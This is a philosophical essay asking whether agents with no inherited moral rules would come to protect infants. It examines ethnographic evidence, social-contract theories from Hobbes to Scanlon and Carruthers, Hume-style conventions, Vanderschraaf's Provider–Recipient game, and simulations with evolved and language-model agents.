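Independent societies might still arrive at similar rules because they all face similar problems. In 2019 Oliver Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They searched ethnographic reports on 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of behaviour:

- helping relatives
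- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed goods fairly
- respecting other people's property

They found 962 judgments, and in 961 of them people regarded the behaviour as good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired a man who dared to steal openly from others. The reports did not mention every behaviour for every society, so some disagreement may have gone unrecorded. Even so, the agreement is remarkable among peoples so far apart. It doesn't prove that the norms are inborn. Cofnas thinks that people with similar impulses who face the same challenges could arrive at the same general themes independently.

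That supports the expectation that an untaught society would develop morality, but it gives less reason to expect that this morality would protect newborns. Curry and his colleagues drew on the same archive in which Daly and Wilson had found so much infanticide. Both results can be true because a people can sincerely praise those who help their relatives and also let a mother abandon a baby the family has not yet accepted as its own. Some families killed a newborn so that they could feed its older siblings, and they may have thought of this as helping relatives.

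Cooperation also best explains rules among people who can help one another, which a baby can't do. Its relatives may value it, and the group may want it as a future member, but these reasons to spare it are weaker if nobody wants the infant and it is unlikely to grow up. Curry's seven behaviours do not include sparing such an infant, so his results can't show whether people in the 60 societies thought they had to spare one.

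### Why there is no natural experiment

Every people that ethnographers have described already had rules, and settlers who founded new communities brought the rules they had been raised with. The founders of the kibbutzim changed how children grew up more thoroughly than almost anyone, but the adults who looked after the children had learned in ordinary families that harming a baby is forbidden. Some prehistoric people might have lived without norms. An archaeologist can sometimes tell from an infant's skeleton how the child died, but not whether anyone blamed the person responsible.

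The few children who grew up without normal human company are no substitute. They had no group in which rules could develop, and neglect had often damaged them so badly that one can't tell what a healthy child would have done.

Linguists have been able to study a language that arose among children who hadn't inherited one. When Nicaragua opened new schools for deaf children in the late 1970s and early 1980s, many of the pupils had no sign language, and their teachers didn't know one. The children began to combine the gestures they had used at home, and younger pupils developed these into a full language. This was possible because hearing adults could feed and look after deaf children without giving them a language they could use. But it is hard to see how adults could raise children without giving them any norms. They would have to keep a group of babies alive for years and never show anger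 or approval at anything the children did to one another.

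## What contractors without moral beliefs would agree about infants

Philosophers can imagine people who have no moral rules and ask which ones they would adopt, an experiment nobody can run with real children. In social-contract theories the contractors' agreement is hypothetical, so it doesn't matter that nobody ever made it.

In *The Animals Issue*, Carruthers insists that contractors must either have no moral beliefs or set aside the ones they have. He accepts that some contract theories relax this condition and let the parties appeal to values they already hold. Theories that keep the condition make the contractors uninformed agents by design.

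Contractors without moral beliefs still know many facts, including how helpless babies are, how mothers become attached to them and what happens in a famine. What they would agree about infants depends on what they know about themselves and what they want, and the main theories differ on both.

| Theorist | What the parties know about themselves | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Everything | To stay alive and safe |
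| Gauthier | Everything | As much as possible of whatever each of them happens to want |
| Rawls | Nothing particular, such as their sex, talents or social position | Goods that are useful to anyone, such as wealth and self-respect |
| Scanlon | Everything | Rules that nobody could reasonably reject |

### Hobbes and the mother's power

In *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, chapter 20 of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes asks who rules a child in the state of nature, where there is no government and no law of marriage. He answers that the mother does, unless the parents have made a contract about it. His reasons are that only she can say who the father is, and that the infant is in her power first, "so as she may either nourish or expose it". If she feeds it, it owes her its life and must obey her. If she exposes it and someone else finds and feeds it, it must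 obey that person instead.

Hobbes thinks parents' authority over a child comes from the child's consent, not from begetting it. A newborn can't consent, so he supposes that everyone promises obedience to whoever has the power to save or destroy them. He treats defeated soldiers in much the same way. A victor who hasn't promised to spare a prisoner may still kill him, and the prisoner owes the victor nothing until they come to terms. A mother who has just given birth is in the victor's position. She has promised the infant nothing, and for Hobbes injustice is breaking a covenant, so she does the infant no injustice by leaving it to die.

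People in Hobbes's state of nature therefore have no prohibition on killing infants. They have a selfish reason to rescue some, since the rescuer gains a subject, much as Greeks and Romans who took in exposed babies often gained a slave. A government could forbid exposing infants, and its subjects would have to obey, but it could also repeal the law at any time.

Feminist readers have argued about this passage for decades. Carole Pateman and others see a contradiction between the power Hobbes gives mothers in the state of nature and the subjection of wives in the societies he describes. Some recent interpreters think that the mother's authority differs in kind from a conqueror's, and that Hobbes's emphasis on preserving the child shows he was aware of how much people depend on one another. This may better describe what happens once she has decided to feed the baby, but it doesn't give her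 a duty to feed it.

### Gauthier and people with nothing to offer

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest alone. Margaret Moore quotes his claim that it can come from "the non-moral premises of rational choice". His agents each want as much as they can get, and they discover that they all do better if they all accept certain limits on how they pursue it. In his theory, morality consists of those limits. Moore points out that this easily explains why people would keep the rules, since doing so furthers their interests.

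It also means that nobody has a reason to accept limits for the sake of someone they can't expect to benefit from. Gauthier acknowledges this, and says that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside such a morality. He does not include healthy infants in this list.

It is not obvious whether the contractors' agreement would protect infants. A newborn can't agree to anything, but Eggers argues in *Applied ethics* that this alone does not exclude small children, because modern contractarians such as Gauthier rely on a purely hypothetical agreement. We can ask what a baby would accept if it could bargain. This answers the objection that a baby can't consent, but not the objection that it has nothing to offer in return.

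Adults who expect to need workers and defenders in fifteen or twenty years have a reason to keep a healthy baby alive. The reason is weaker if the group already has more children than it can feed, and it disappears if the child will never be able to work. Gauthier's agents may also love their own children. Two fathers who care nothing for each other could still agree that neither will harm the other's baby, since each gains more from his own child's safety than he loses by leaving the other's alone. This agreement protects a baby from the neighbours, but neither father has a reason to ask for a clause protecting it from its own parents.

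### Rawls and the veil of ignorance

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls held that the principles of justice are those that rational people would choose in a hypothetical situation of equality. These people are behind a "veil of ignorance", where they know general facts about human life but not their own sex, talents, wealth or plans. Someone who might turn out to be a slave has a selfish reason to reject slavery. Rawls used this method to choose principles for a society's institutions, and other philosophers, including Carruthers, extended it to morality as a whole.

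The method would protect infants very well if a contractor might turn out to be one. Anyone who could find herself an unwanted newborn girl when the veil lifted would insist on a full prohibition on killing infants, and would want it to bind parents most of all. But Boonin-Vail points out in *Contractarianism Gone Wild* (1994) that the contractors know they are rational. They therefore know they aren't infants, and have no obvious selfish reason to give infants moral standing.

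A theorist could hide this from them as well. The philosopher Tom Regan proposed something similar for animals, arguing that the contractors should not know their own species. Carruthers answers that the veil hides facts that people widely agree are morally irrelevant, such as race and sex, and that most people don't think species is irrelevant. He concedes that the veil's designer relies on moral beliefs, even though the contractors have none. A designer from ancient Athens might have hidden people's wealth and talents but seen no reason to hide whether their fathers had accepted them into the household.

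Rawls also asks his contractors to choose on behalf of their family lines. Carruthers considers this in *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of his 1992 book. Contractors know that they will probably have children and love them, so it seems reasonable for them to demand rights for every child of a rational agent. In his lecture notes, *Contractualism on animals (1)*, he objects that not everyone has children, so some contractors might gamble on not needing the protection. Infanticide raises a further difficulty, because a contractor who wants her family line to survive may want the freedom to give up a newborn in a famine so that its brothers and sisters can live.

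Rawls protects infants most directly through his account of who is owed justice. He includes everyone with the capacity for moral personality, which means having a plan of life and a sense of justice, even if that capacity has not yet developed. This covers unwanted babies as well as wanted ones, though perhaps not a baby too severely disabled ever to develop the capacity. But he counts undeveloped capacities partly because people already believe that infants have rights, and he wants his theory to match their considered judgments. That is a sensible way to test a theory of justice, but it doesn't help show that agents with no inherited morality would reach the prohibition, because Rawls takes it from people who have already learned it.

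### Scanlon and the infant's objection

T. M. Scanlon's contractors know who they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, he thinks an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement. People may object to a principle because it burdens them, but they must withdraw the objection if every alternative would burden somebody else more.

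Suppose a woman doesn't want her newborn, and a family in the next village would raise it. A rule against killing it would require her to walk there and perhaps feel some shame, but without the rule the infant could be killed. If the infant's objection counts, she can't reasonably reject the rule, even if she has no feelings for the child. In a famine where nobody else can feed the infant, her three-year-old might die if she follows the rule, and then her objection is much closer in strength to the infant's.

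The same reasoning applies to neglect. Scanlon thinks we must prevent something very bad from happening to someone if we can do so with only a slight or moderate sacrifice, so a traveller who finds an abandoned baby must at least carry it to safety. Nursing a baby for two years is more than a moderate sacrifice. But Elizabeth Ashford has argued that Scanlon's method requires even great sacrifices when the harm they would prevent is much worse, and on that view a mother would seldom be free to let an infant starve.

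All this assumes that the infant's objection counts, although an infant can't make one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Scanlon's suggestion that trustees could consider principles on behalf of animals, and a trustee could do the same for a newborn. Carruthers thinks trustees for animals would make the theory circular, since the contractors would have no motive to appoint them unless they already believed that animals deserved protection. He adds that if animals had trustees, he sees no good reason why mountains and ancient buildings shouldn't. His objection about motive applies equally to trustees for infants.

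Perhaps the adult the baby will become could object instead. Carruthers allows that hurting a baby may violate that future adult's rights. Killing the baby is harder to rule out this way, because then there will never be an adult to complain. He says the contractors would need a further principle that it is wrong to prevent a rational agent from coming into existence, which would also have consequences for abortion and contraception. Philosophers who apply Scanlon's theory to human extinction face a similar problem, since extinction would leave nobody in the future to reject the principles that allowed it.

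Scanlon can avoid much of this because he never accepted the strict condition. He does not claim that anyone can show what is reasonable from outside morality, and his parties already want to be able to justify themselves to others. He also regards infancy as a normal stage in the life of a being who will come to understand reasons, so he has grounds for including babies among those others. An agent who starts with these commitments could reach a prohibition that covers nearly all infants, but that agent would not be uninformed.

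### Carruthers's argument from social stability

Carruthers keeps the strict condition and still concludes that infants have full moral standing. His main argument uses only facts about what adults feel and do.

1. Contractors want rules that keep the peace. They will reject a rule that people in general could not bring themselves to live by without brainwashing.
2. They know that people usually care about their infants and aged relatives as deeply as about anything, and that this is part of human nature.
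3. If infants had no moral standing, society would protect them at most as it protects property, for the sake of the adults who care about them.
4. The state may destroy property in the public interest if it compensates the owner. It could therefore use a baby in a painful medical experiment and pay the parents.
5. Parents would resist with violence, and others would join them.
6. Contractors can foresee this, so they give moral standing to all human beings.

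In the 1992 chapter, Carruthers uses the example of a Mercedes to show how children differ from property. The owner parks the car across the entrance to a mine shaft, trapping someone who would otherwise have to wait five days to get out. The trapped person may destroy the car to escape, even if the owner adores it and nobody's life is in danger. No parent would calmly accept the killing of a child for the same purpose.

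The argument also gives childless contractors, who might otherwise veto rights for babies, a reason to accept them. They may not care about infants, but they don't want to live among furious parents. Carruthers holds that contractors have different reasons for granting standing to infants and to one another, but that both groups end up with similar basic rights, so infants are not second-class members of the moral community.

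Steps 1 to 5 are plausible, at least for babies whose parents have become attached to them. The last step is weak because contractors have options other than treating babies like cars or giving them moral standing. People would also resist violently if hospitals could seize their kidneys and pay them compensation. We prevent this by giving each person a very strong right over their own body, without concluding that kidneys have moral standing. Contractors could likewise forbid anyone to take a baby from its parents for any purpose or at any price, while leaving the parents free to abandon it.

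Loving parents could easily live with a rule that permits abandoning newborns, because they would still be free to keep their own. Nobody would have to brainwash them into accepting it.

### The objection from anthropology

Carruthers considers the objection that many societies have allowed infanticide without collapsing. In his later essay, he mentions societies where a mother might abandon the smaller of twins or a deformed infant, and Inuit groups who are said to have left old people to die in the snow. He has two main replies.

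Traditional beliefs, often religious, may have kept societies stable even though they allowed infanticide. Modern people may question any belief, however old, and contractors can't rely on tradition either. This would matter a great deal for an untaught society, which has no inherited religion to make killing babies bearable.

The reply works well for the twins of Calabar, whose mothers may have wanted to keep them but lived among people who would drive them out. It works less well for Hilarion, whose letter to his wife mentions no god who wanted their daughter dead. In most of the known cases, the parents or their close relatives made the decision, usually within a day or two of the birth. If nobody was taking a baby from parents who loved it, religion had little parental resistance to overcome. Hrdy, whose book Carruthers cites for the abandonment of twins, explains the calm more simply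 by saying that a mother's attachment has often barely begun at that point.

Carruthers also replies that these societies lived on the edge of survival, or that keeping the infant would have placed a heavy burden on individuals. Their members may have believed that infants had full moral standing and still judged that they could not save this one. In his essay, he stresses that the infants died because people withdrew support, not because anyone actively killed them. He compares this to a rescuer who gives up on a drowning swimmer when the current becomes too dangerous.

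The 1992 chapter also covers active killing, using the case of two divers, Doris and Diana, whose diving bell has sunk. They have six hours of oxygen left between them, and rescue is at least twelve hours away. After ten hours, Diana will need an injection that only Doris can give her, so if Doris dies, Diana will too. Carruthers thinks Doris may kill Diana to save herself, and that this doesn't imply Diana has no rights. A starving mother and her newborn are in a similar position, because the baby can't survive without her.

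This account fits peoples like the Tapirapé well, since they loved children and feared starvation. But they buried the extra babies alive, so they resemble the divers, not the exhausted rescuer. Neither comparison fits the wealthy Rajput clans that killed their daughters, the prosperous parents whom Musonius scolded, or societies in which a mother's adultery was a reason to kill her child, because these people were not choosing between one death and several.

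The ethnographic record therefore barely weakens Carruthers's prediction that parents would fight for children they love. But it shows that a society can last for centuries while leaving parents free to give up newborns they don't want, the option his argument overlooks.

### An infant whom nobody wants

Nobody will riot over the death of a baby whom no parent, grandparent or neighbour wanted. Carruthers's discussion of animals rules out the reply that many strangers would be outraged. Activists have used violence in defence of animals, and he says contractors should ignore this threat because it comes from a moral belief and not from an ordinary human attachment. Strangers' outrage at the death of an unwanted baby may also come largely from a moral belief, and then contractors would have to ignore that too.

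The stranger may also feel simple pity, and Boonin-Vail shows how contractors might weigh it. A contractor behind the veil does not know whether she will be someone distressed by animal suffering or someone who profits from it, so she compares the worst outcomes. He thinks she would accept a ban on factory farming, because the distress is serious and the benefit of slightly tastier or cheaper food is trivial. She would not accept a ban on private homosexual acts, because the ban would be far worse for gay people than permission would be for those who disapprove.

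This reasoning might or might not lead contractors to ban infanticide. A ban is a heavy burden for a woman who would then have to raise a child alone in poverty, probably heavier than a stranger's distress at the killing. The burden is much lighter if she can give the baby to someone else. Contractors might therefore agree that nobody may kill an infant whom somebody else is willing to raise. In a rich country with couples waiting to adopt, this rule would protect almost every healthy newborn. It would give the least protection to severely disabled infants and to any infant in a famine.

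In the 1992 chapter, Carruthers also makes a slippery slope argument that would cover these infants. He argues that a rule giving rights only to rational agents would invite abuse, because there is no sharp boundary between a baby and an adult and most people are not very theoretical. Unscrupulous people would go on to deny rights to those they considered stupid or deviant. There is a sharp boundary between humans and other animals, so contractors would be safer giving rights to every human being.

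This is a good reason not to make rights depend on intelligence, but a society can create a sharp boundary where nature has none. Athenians carried a baby around the hearth and the Ifaluk gave it a name, and afterwards everyone knew it belonged to the community. We have no evidence that these customs made adults less safe. Contractors who feared a slippery slope could choose such a ceremony instead of birth as the boundary. Birth has the advantage that no one can postpone it to get rid of a child.

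In his lecture notes, Carruthers replaces the slippery slope argument with one about sympathy. People naturally feel for anyone with a human form, and someone who learned to suppress this feeling towards babies might become a "moral monster" who could suppress it towards anybody. The evidence for this psychological claim is poor. Carruthers says, when he sets out the anthropological objection, that peoples who practised infanticide could be tender towards the children they kept.

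### Animals and degrees of standing

Boonin-Vail argues that if Carruthers's method gives infants moral standing, it gives animals standing too. Carruthers thinks contractors would want people to have sympathetic characters, because sympathetic people treat other humans better. A sympathetic person who helps an injured dog does it for the dog's sake. So contractors have a reason, ultimately the benefit to humans, to want people to treat animals as mattering in themselves. They have the same kind of reason to want people to treat infants that way.

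In his book Carruthers called the moral standing of animals an illusion that people of good character naturally fall into but that theoretical reflection corrects. Boonin-Vail replies that the standing of infants must then be an illusion too, because on reflection it also rests on the interests of rational adults. He claims only that animals and non-rational humans either both have full moral standing or both lack it.

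Carruthers's later essay suggests a partial answer. He argues that the link between kindness to animals and kindness to people is a product of Western culture, where families keep pets and teach children not to hurt them. In a society that treats animals only as livestock, a man might slaughter a dog painfully and still be gentle with people. He also says that people in some cultures don't keep pets, and that owners seldom love their pets as deeply as their relatives. Attachment to infants, by contrast, is part of human nature, so contractors everywhere must allow for it.

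This gives contractors a stronger reason to protect babies than to protect dogs. But the reason still concerns adults, which matters when no other adult is involved. Carruthers imagines an astronaut called Astrid who has left Earth forever and can't contact anyone. If she gave birth on board and killed the baby, she would cause no unrest. Carruthers can say that the baby still has a right to life, even though the contractors' reason for granting it is absent. Astrid could accept that this is the rule and still ask why she should follow it now. If she had no other reason to care about the baby, the argument from stability would not give her one.

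Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, questions the assumption that a being must have either full moral standing or none. He argues that contract theories like Gauthier's can give standing to more beings than their critics, or Gauthier himself, sometimes suggest. They can justify equal standing for human persons in some respects, and enough standing for many animals to require us to treat them decently. They may also give some beings more standing than others, but he thinks this need not justify oppression.

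Graded standing for infants would fit what contractors know about how adults feel. They could forbid anyone to torment a newborn or kill it on a whim, allow its parents to let it die in desperate circumstances, and strengthen its protection as people became attached to it. Many of the societies that accepted infanticide had roughly this kind of rule. This is a real prohibition, but weaker than the one most people now profess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes ordinary opinion as holding that an infant already has the same full moral status as an adult.

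## Whether repeated dealings would produce protection for infants

Real people can arrive at rules without anyone proposing or agreeing to them. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each could save more of his crop with the other's help. If they will never meet again, the farmer who gets help first has no selfish reason to return it, so the other won't offer it and both lose corn. If they are neighbours for life, a farmer who fails to return the help this year will harvest alone next year. Once word gets round, everyone else in the valley may refuse to work with him too.

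### How a convention arises

*Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* (Sugden, 2019) restates Hume's account of convention using conditions from the American philosopher David Lewis. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that everyone follows, expects the others to follow, and prefers to follow if the others do. Hume adds that everyone is better off than they would be with no pattern at all. None of this requires a promise or a moral belief. Hume thought that rules about property grew up slowly in this way, as people kept discovering how inconvenient it was to break them.

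Sugden's own example is a custom from British working-class communities before the welfare state. When a worker fell ill, his workmates took up a collection for him. Suppose there are five workers, one of them falls ill each week at random, and each of the others gives a shilling, which is worth three to a man who can't earn. They help only workers in good standing. A worker loses his good standing if he refuses to give when he should, and regains it the next time he gives. Refusing saves him one shilling, but he has a one-in-five chance of being the sick man next week and missing help worth twelve. On average that costs him 2.4 shillings, so he does better to give unless the group is likely to break up first.

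Self-interest explains why the workers pay, but they have a norm only if they also blame those who don't. Sugden traces this blame to resentment. A man who has always paid expects his workmates to pay when he is sick. He resents anyone who deliberately doesn't, and others who follow the custom sympathise with him. This account avoids much of the moralization problem, because each worker depends on the others to pay and so cares from the start whether they do.

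Repeated dealings give people very little reason to protect a newborn, because it has no expectations to disappoint and can't complain. A workmate who stops paying weakens everyone's insurance, but a woman's neighbours may lose nothing if she leaves her baby in the bush.

### People who cannot contribute

Critics of theories that base justice on mutual advantage raise the vulnerability objection. If the rules of justice are those that benefit everyone who follows them, then the people who follow them owe nothing to someone who can never give anything back. Yet most of us think justice should above all protect people who cannot reciprocate.

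Hume had described much the same problem in his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. The "laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, he wrote, but we would not "lie under any restraint of justice with regard to them", and they could own nothing. He was uneasy about where this might lead, noting that Europeans had been tempted to think of the native peoples of America in this way and had often thrown off even the restraints of humanity.

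Infants are even weaker than Hume's creatures, although most infants, unlike the creatures, grow up. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, points out that people can contribute by producing things or by refraining from harm. An infant can't yet contribute in either way, because it can't produce anything or harm anyone. Gauthier did not list healthy infants among those outside his morality of mutual advantage, but the philosopher Peter Vallentyne interprets him as excluding children too. In a passage quoted in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022), Vallentyne argues that children offer able adults nothing the adults could not get without the children's agreement.

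### Vanderschraaf's Provider–Recipient game

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf has tried to answer the objection without giving up mutual advantage. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), he argues that the objection assumes a Contribution Requirement, meaning that only people who contribute may share in the benefits. He thinks a theory of mutual advantage can do without this requirement. To show that self-interested people could keep a more generous rule, he devised the Provider–Recipient game, which he developed further in his 2019 book *Strategic Justice*.

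As Eriksson describes it, the game goes on for an indefinite number of rounds, with new partners each time. In each round, a provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer a recipient. An active recipient can refuse the offer and destroy the good, while a passive recipient must take whatever the provider gives. Roles are assigned at random, so someone who provides in one round may be a passive recipient in the next. A few players may be passive in every round.

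The players also keep track of who is guilty. A provider becomes guilty by offering less than half to an innocent partner. The strategy that protects passive recipients has two parts:

- Providers offer half to innocent recipients and nothing to guilty ones.
- Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and refuse any offer from a guilty one, however generous.

A passive recipient can't punish a provider who keeps everything, but the provider's later partners can.

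We can work through the game with invented numbers for a village of six. Five villagers take turns in all the roles, while the sixth is always passive. In each round, three of the five provide. The recipients are the other two, one active and one helpless that day, and the sixth villager. A whole good is worth 10 to whoever keeps it and half is worth 7, because the first half meets the most urgent needs. Over ten rounds, each of the five can expect to provide six times, twice for each kind of recipient, and to receive four times, twice as an active recipient and twice as a passive one.

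| Rule in the village | Expected total for each of the five over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Share with nobody (and nobody destroys anything) | 60 |
| Share only with active recipients | 68 |
| Share with every innocent recipient | 70 |
| Share with every innocent recipient except the sixth villager | 76 |

Suppose the village shares with every innocent recipient. A provider paired with the sixth villager can gain 3 by keeping the whole good, but she then becomes guilty. Nobody will share with her when she is a recipient, and active recipients will destroy what she produces. She will earn something only when she provides for passive recipients, so she will average 4 a round instead of 7. She gains 3 once and then loses an average of 3 in every later round, so sharing is better for her if she can expect more than one further round. This is true if the chance of another round is always above one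 half.

A set of strategies is an equilibrium if nobody can gain by departing from it alone. In this village, universal sharing is an equilibrium even though the sixth villager never gives anyone anything. Recipients don't have to refuse a guilty provider's offer as long as everyone believes they would, although we might doubt that a hungry person would give up her own share by refusing.

Vanderschraaf also considers a less lucky person, who provides only for passive recipients. He finds that she still does better when people share with everyone than when they share only with active recipients, if she is passive herself more than 29.29% of the time. In the village, the corresponding figure is 30%, because she loses 3 each time she gives and gains 7 each time she receives while passive, assuming she provides in all her other rounds.

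### Why this insurance does not cover newborns

Helping the sick and the old is a kind of insurance for an adult, since she may be sick next month and will probably be old one day. But she will never be a newborn again, and no rule the village adopts now can undo the feeding she received as one, so insurance gives her no reason to help newborns. Selfish adults could look after one another in sickness and old age and leave newborns out, just as the most profitable rule in the village leaves out the sixth villager.

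Eriksson nevertheless thinks that self-interested people would include most children, because they are helpless only for a time and will be able to provide later. Gauthier's contractors had the same reason to keep healthy babies, but it is weaker than it looks. Some of the adults who feed a baby will die before it can contribute much. Its work will benefit the whole village, but its mother carries most of the burden of raising it, so each household would prefer that others raise the next generation. Its mother may also have another baby who could provide instead.

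The villagers could deal with the unequal burdens by tying infant care to something adults need. For example, they might refuse to support anyone in old age if that person had let an infant die. A woman would then have a selfish reason to feed her newborn, even if she felt nothing for it and it would never be able to work. This is how the sixth villager gets his share, but the arrangement works only if the villagers already treat letting an infant die as an offence.

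Attachment might protect some infants without any sanction. Eriksson discusses the ideas that vulnerable people contribute by giving love and that they have a claim to protection because some provider loves them. She objects that nobody's life should depend on making another person feel loved, and that a severely disabled child may have no one who loves it once its parents die. A newborn can be in this position from birth if its mother is indifferent to it and nobody else has held it yet.

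### What the game proves

Eriksson's main objection is that the able villagers get 70 each by sharing with everyone and 76 by leaving out the sixth villager, so they have no reason to choose the rule that includes him. She accepts that punishment could keep universal sharing going, but she thinks Vanderschraaf has given self-interested people no reason to set up such a system. He has also replaced the demand that people contribute with the weaker demand that they contribute if they can, which she regards as a moral assumption from other theories of justice. If she is right, villagers who begin with that assumption aren't uninformed agents.

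She thinks the theory is more promising as an explanation of why people feel as they do about sharing. Our ancestors may have gained from sharing in general, and working out who would never repay them may not have been worth the trouble. This could help newborns whose prospects are uncertain, but not those whose prospects people thought they could judge at a glance, such as a baby with a visible deformity or the smaller of twins.

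Sugden agrees with Eriksson that the arrangement is not mutually advantageous. He thinks practices of mutual aid grow out of dealings between pairs, as with the farmers, and two self-interested people would never begin one if only one of them could help. But he thinks an existing practice might expand. People used to the rule that everyone who isn't sick should contribute could easily come to understand it as meaning that everyone who can contribute should. They might also think it inhumane to refuse to help a workmate who had never been able to contribute. Self-interest would then keep the wider practice going, and people would feel morally obliged to follow it.

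Sugden considers this a duty of humanity, not of justice, but he doesn't think that makes it weaker. In Hume's Britain, the law required every parish to support the destitute and look after pauper children. In *Reply to Critics* (2021), Vanderschraaf considers how he might build Hume's laws of humanity into his theory.

Hume thought people blame a father who neglects his children because neglect shows that he lacks natural feeling. That protects infants regardless of what they can offer, and it explains why a community would blame a man who was cruel to a baby he could easily have fed. The protection is weaker when the parent is a starving mother or a father like Hilarion, because neighbours who thought such choices normal wouldn't see them as signs that the parent lacked feeling.

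Von Platz (2022) argues in *The silver bullet* that Vanderschraaf's game misses the point of the vulnerability objection. The game shows that a system of mutual advantage can include concern for the vulnerable in some situations, but the objection is that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in all relevant situations. Van Schoelandt separates three claims critics might be making: that such a system can't protect the vulnerable, that it doesn't guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them. A single example like Vanderschraaf's is enough to refute the first claim. Van Schoelandt accepts the second, so defenders have to argue that a theory of justice doesn't need to guarantee protection. He leaves whether protection is likely to future research.

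For an untaught society, how likely it is to protect infants matters more than whether it is guaranteed to. Some ancient peoples reportedly reared all their children, so we hardly need a game to show that protection is possible. A guarantee matters for judging whether mutual advantage is an adequate theory of justice, but a society could come to protect its infants without one. We can't tell from Vanderschraaf's game how likely that is, because sharing with the sixth villager and excluding him are both equilibria.

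The game also doesn't single out infants. Vanderschraaf himself concludes that, without the Contribution Requirement, the theory may be too inclusive and could require people to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some animals. If the villagers can protect anyone they decide to treat as innocent, something else has to explain why they would choose newborns.

### How the same sanctions could require exposure

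Boyd and Richerson's result about punishment also applies here, and Eriksson makes the same point about self-interested people. Game theorists have proved similar results, known as folk theorems, for repeated games that players expect to continue for a long time.

Suppose the sixth villager is a baby and one of the five is its mother. The village has a rule that nobody may feed the baby, and anyone who does becomes guilty. If the mother gives the baby half of a good, she loses 3 at once. After that she averages 4 a round, instead of the 7.6 she would have averaged by obeying. If she expects twenty more rounds, she expects to lose another 72. She might love the baby enough to accept this, but on the day of its birth she might not. Her neighbours can enforce the rule without hating the baby, because they keep a whole good each time they refuse to share with her. The people near Calabar who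 drove out the mothers of twins seem to have had a rule much like this.

A rule about killing infants can't last if it leaves too few children to replace the adults, but it could still require parents to abandon a second-born twin, or any child with a deformity, to die. Repeated dealings therefore favour a rule that keeps enough infants alive, which is much narrower than a ban on killing any infant.

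### Simulated societies

Computer simulations can start with agents that have no habits, unlike any human society. In 2022 Raphael Köster and colleagues trained artificial agents to gather berries in a simulated world. Some berries were poisonous, but the harm came so long after eating that agents had trouble learning to avoid them. Agents that ate a forbidden berry became visibly marked, and others earned a reward for punishing them. When the researchers also forbade a harmless berry, the agents learned to enforce and obey the useful rule sooner, apparently because they got more practice. Because the researchers wrote both rules and the reward for enforcing them, the experiment shows how agents learn to keep a rule but not how they come to have one. The agents also had no young to look after.

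In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) simulated agents that did have young. They put 2,000 agents, each controlled by a small neural network with random settings, on a grid where plants grew. The agents could move, eat, reproduce or give food to a neighbour, and they died when their energy ran out. They learned nothing during their lives, but each offspring inherited a slightly altered copy of its parent's network. The researchers gave no reward for feeding infants, and a parent that fed one lost the energy it gave away.

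Parents nevertheless evolved to feed their offspring, especially in worlds where infants had the most trouble surviving alone, for example because they moved slowly or got less energy from each plant. Where feeding benefited infants more, agents also favoured their own young more strongly. The researchers then removed the agents' ability to recognise their offspring and, in separate runs, had infants appear at random places on the grid. Both changes weakened the pattern, but the random birthplaces weakened it more, so being near its parent evidently did much to get an infant fed.

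This is good evidence that care for infants can evolve without anything resembling moral teaching. Such care may evolve less easily in humans, because these parents' offspring were almost exact copies of them. Their relatedness in Hamilton's rule was close to 1, while a human mother's relatedness to her child is 1/2. The agents also evolved only an inclination to care for their own infants. They could not have developed a norm against letting infants starve, because they had no way to punish a neighbour that did so.

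Simulations that use language models start with much more inherited from humans, since the models have learned from enormous amounts of human writing. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to play hunter-gatherers who could collect plants, hunt, talk, share food, rob and fight. Their infants were born so weak that they usually needed food from a parent to survive. The researchers told each agent which kind of morality it had, and its offspring inherited that morality unchanged. Selfish agents reproduced but didn't care for their young. Kin-focused agents cared for their families, reciprocal agents also helped others who shared their concern for the group, and universal agents helped everyone.

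Each run began with two agents of each type. The table shows, for each type, how many runs had at least one agent alive after 80 steps.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of food, moral types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

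Selfish agents survived in only four of the 20 runs, which fits the idea that cooperation is advantageous. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that universal agents do best when it is hard to judge others. The runs with hidden types fit that conclusion, but when agents had less time to talk, reciprocal agents survived in three runs and universal agents in two. With only four runs in most settings, one different outcome could change the ranking.

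We can learn little from these agents about what an uninformed agent would do. In a separate test, kin-focused parents gave their children food even when doing so nearly killed the parents, while selfish parents kept the food. But the researchers had told them to care for their families or for themselves, so this mostly shows that the models followed instructions. The experiment can show which existing moralities survive under given conditions, but not how agents without a morality would acquire one. Zhou and colleagues counted survivors of each type, and we can't learn from these counts whether agents came to blame parents who let their infants starve.

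A closer test would combine features of these experiments. Agents with random networks would have helpless infants, as in the work of Taylor-Davies and colleagues, but they could also see how others treated their young and refuse to share food with anyone they chose. The researchers would build in no reward for withholding food. If agents that neglected their infants then came to receive less food from the others, a sanction against neglect would have arisen without teaching. The experiment would need many runs, because the Provider–Recipient game suggests that some groups would punish neglect, while others would ignore it or punish parents who fed an unwanted infant.

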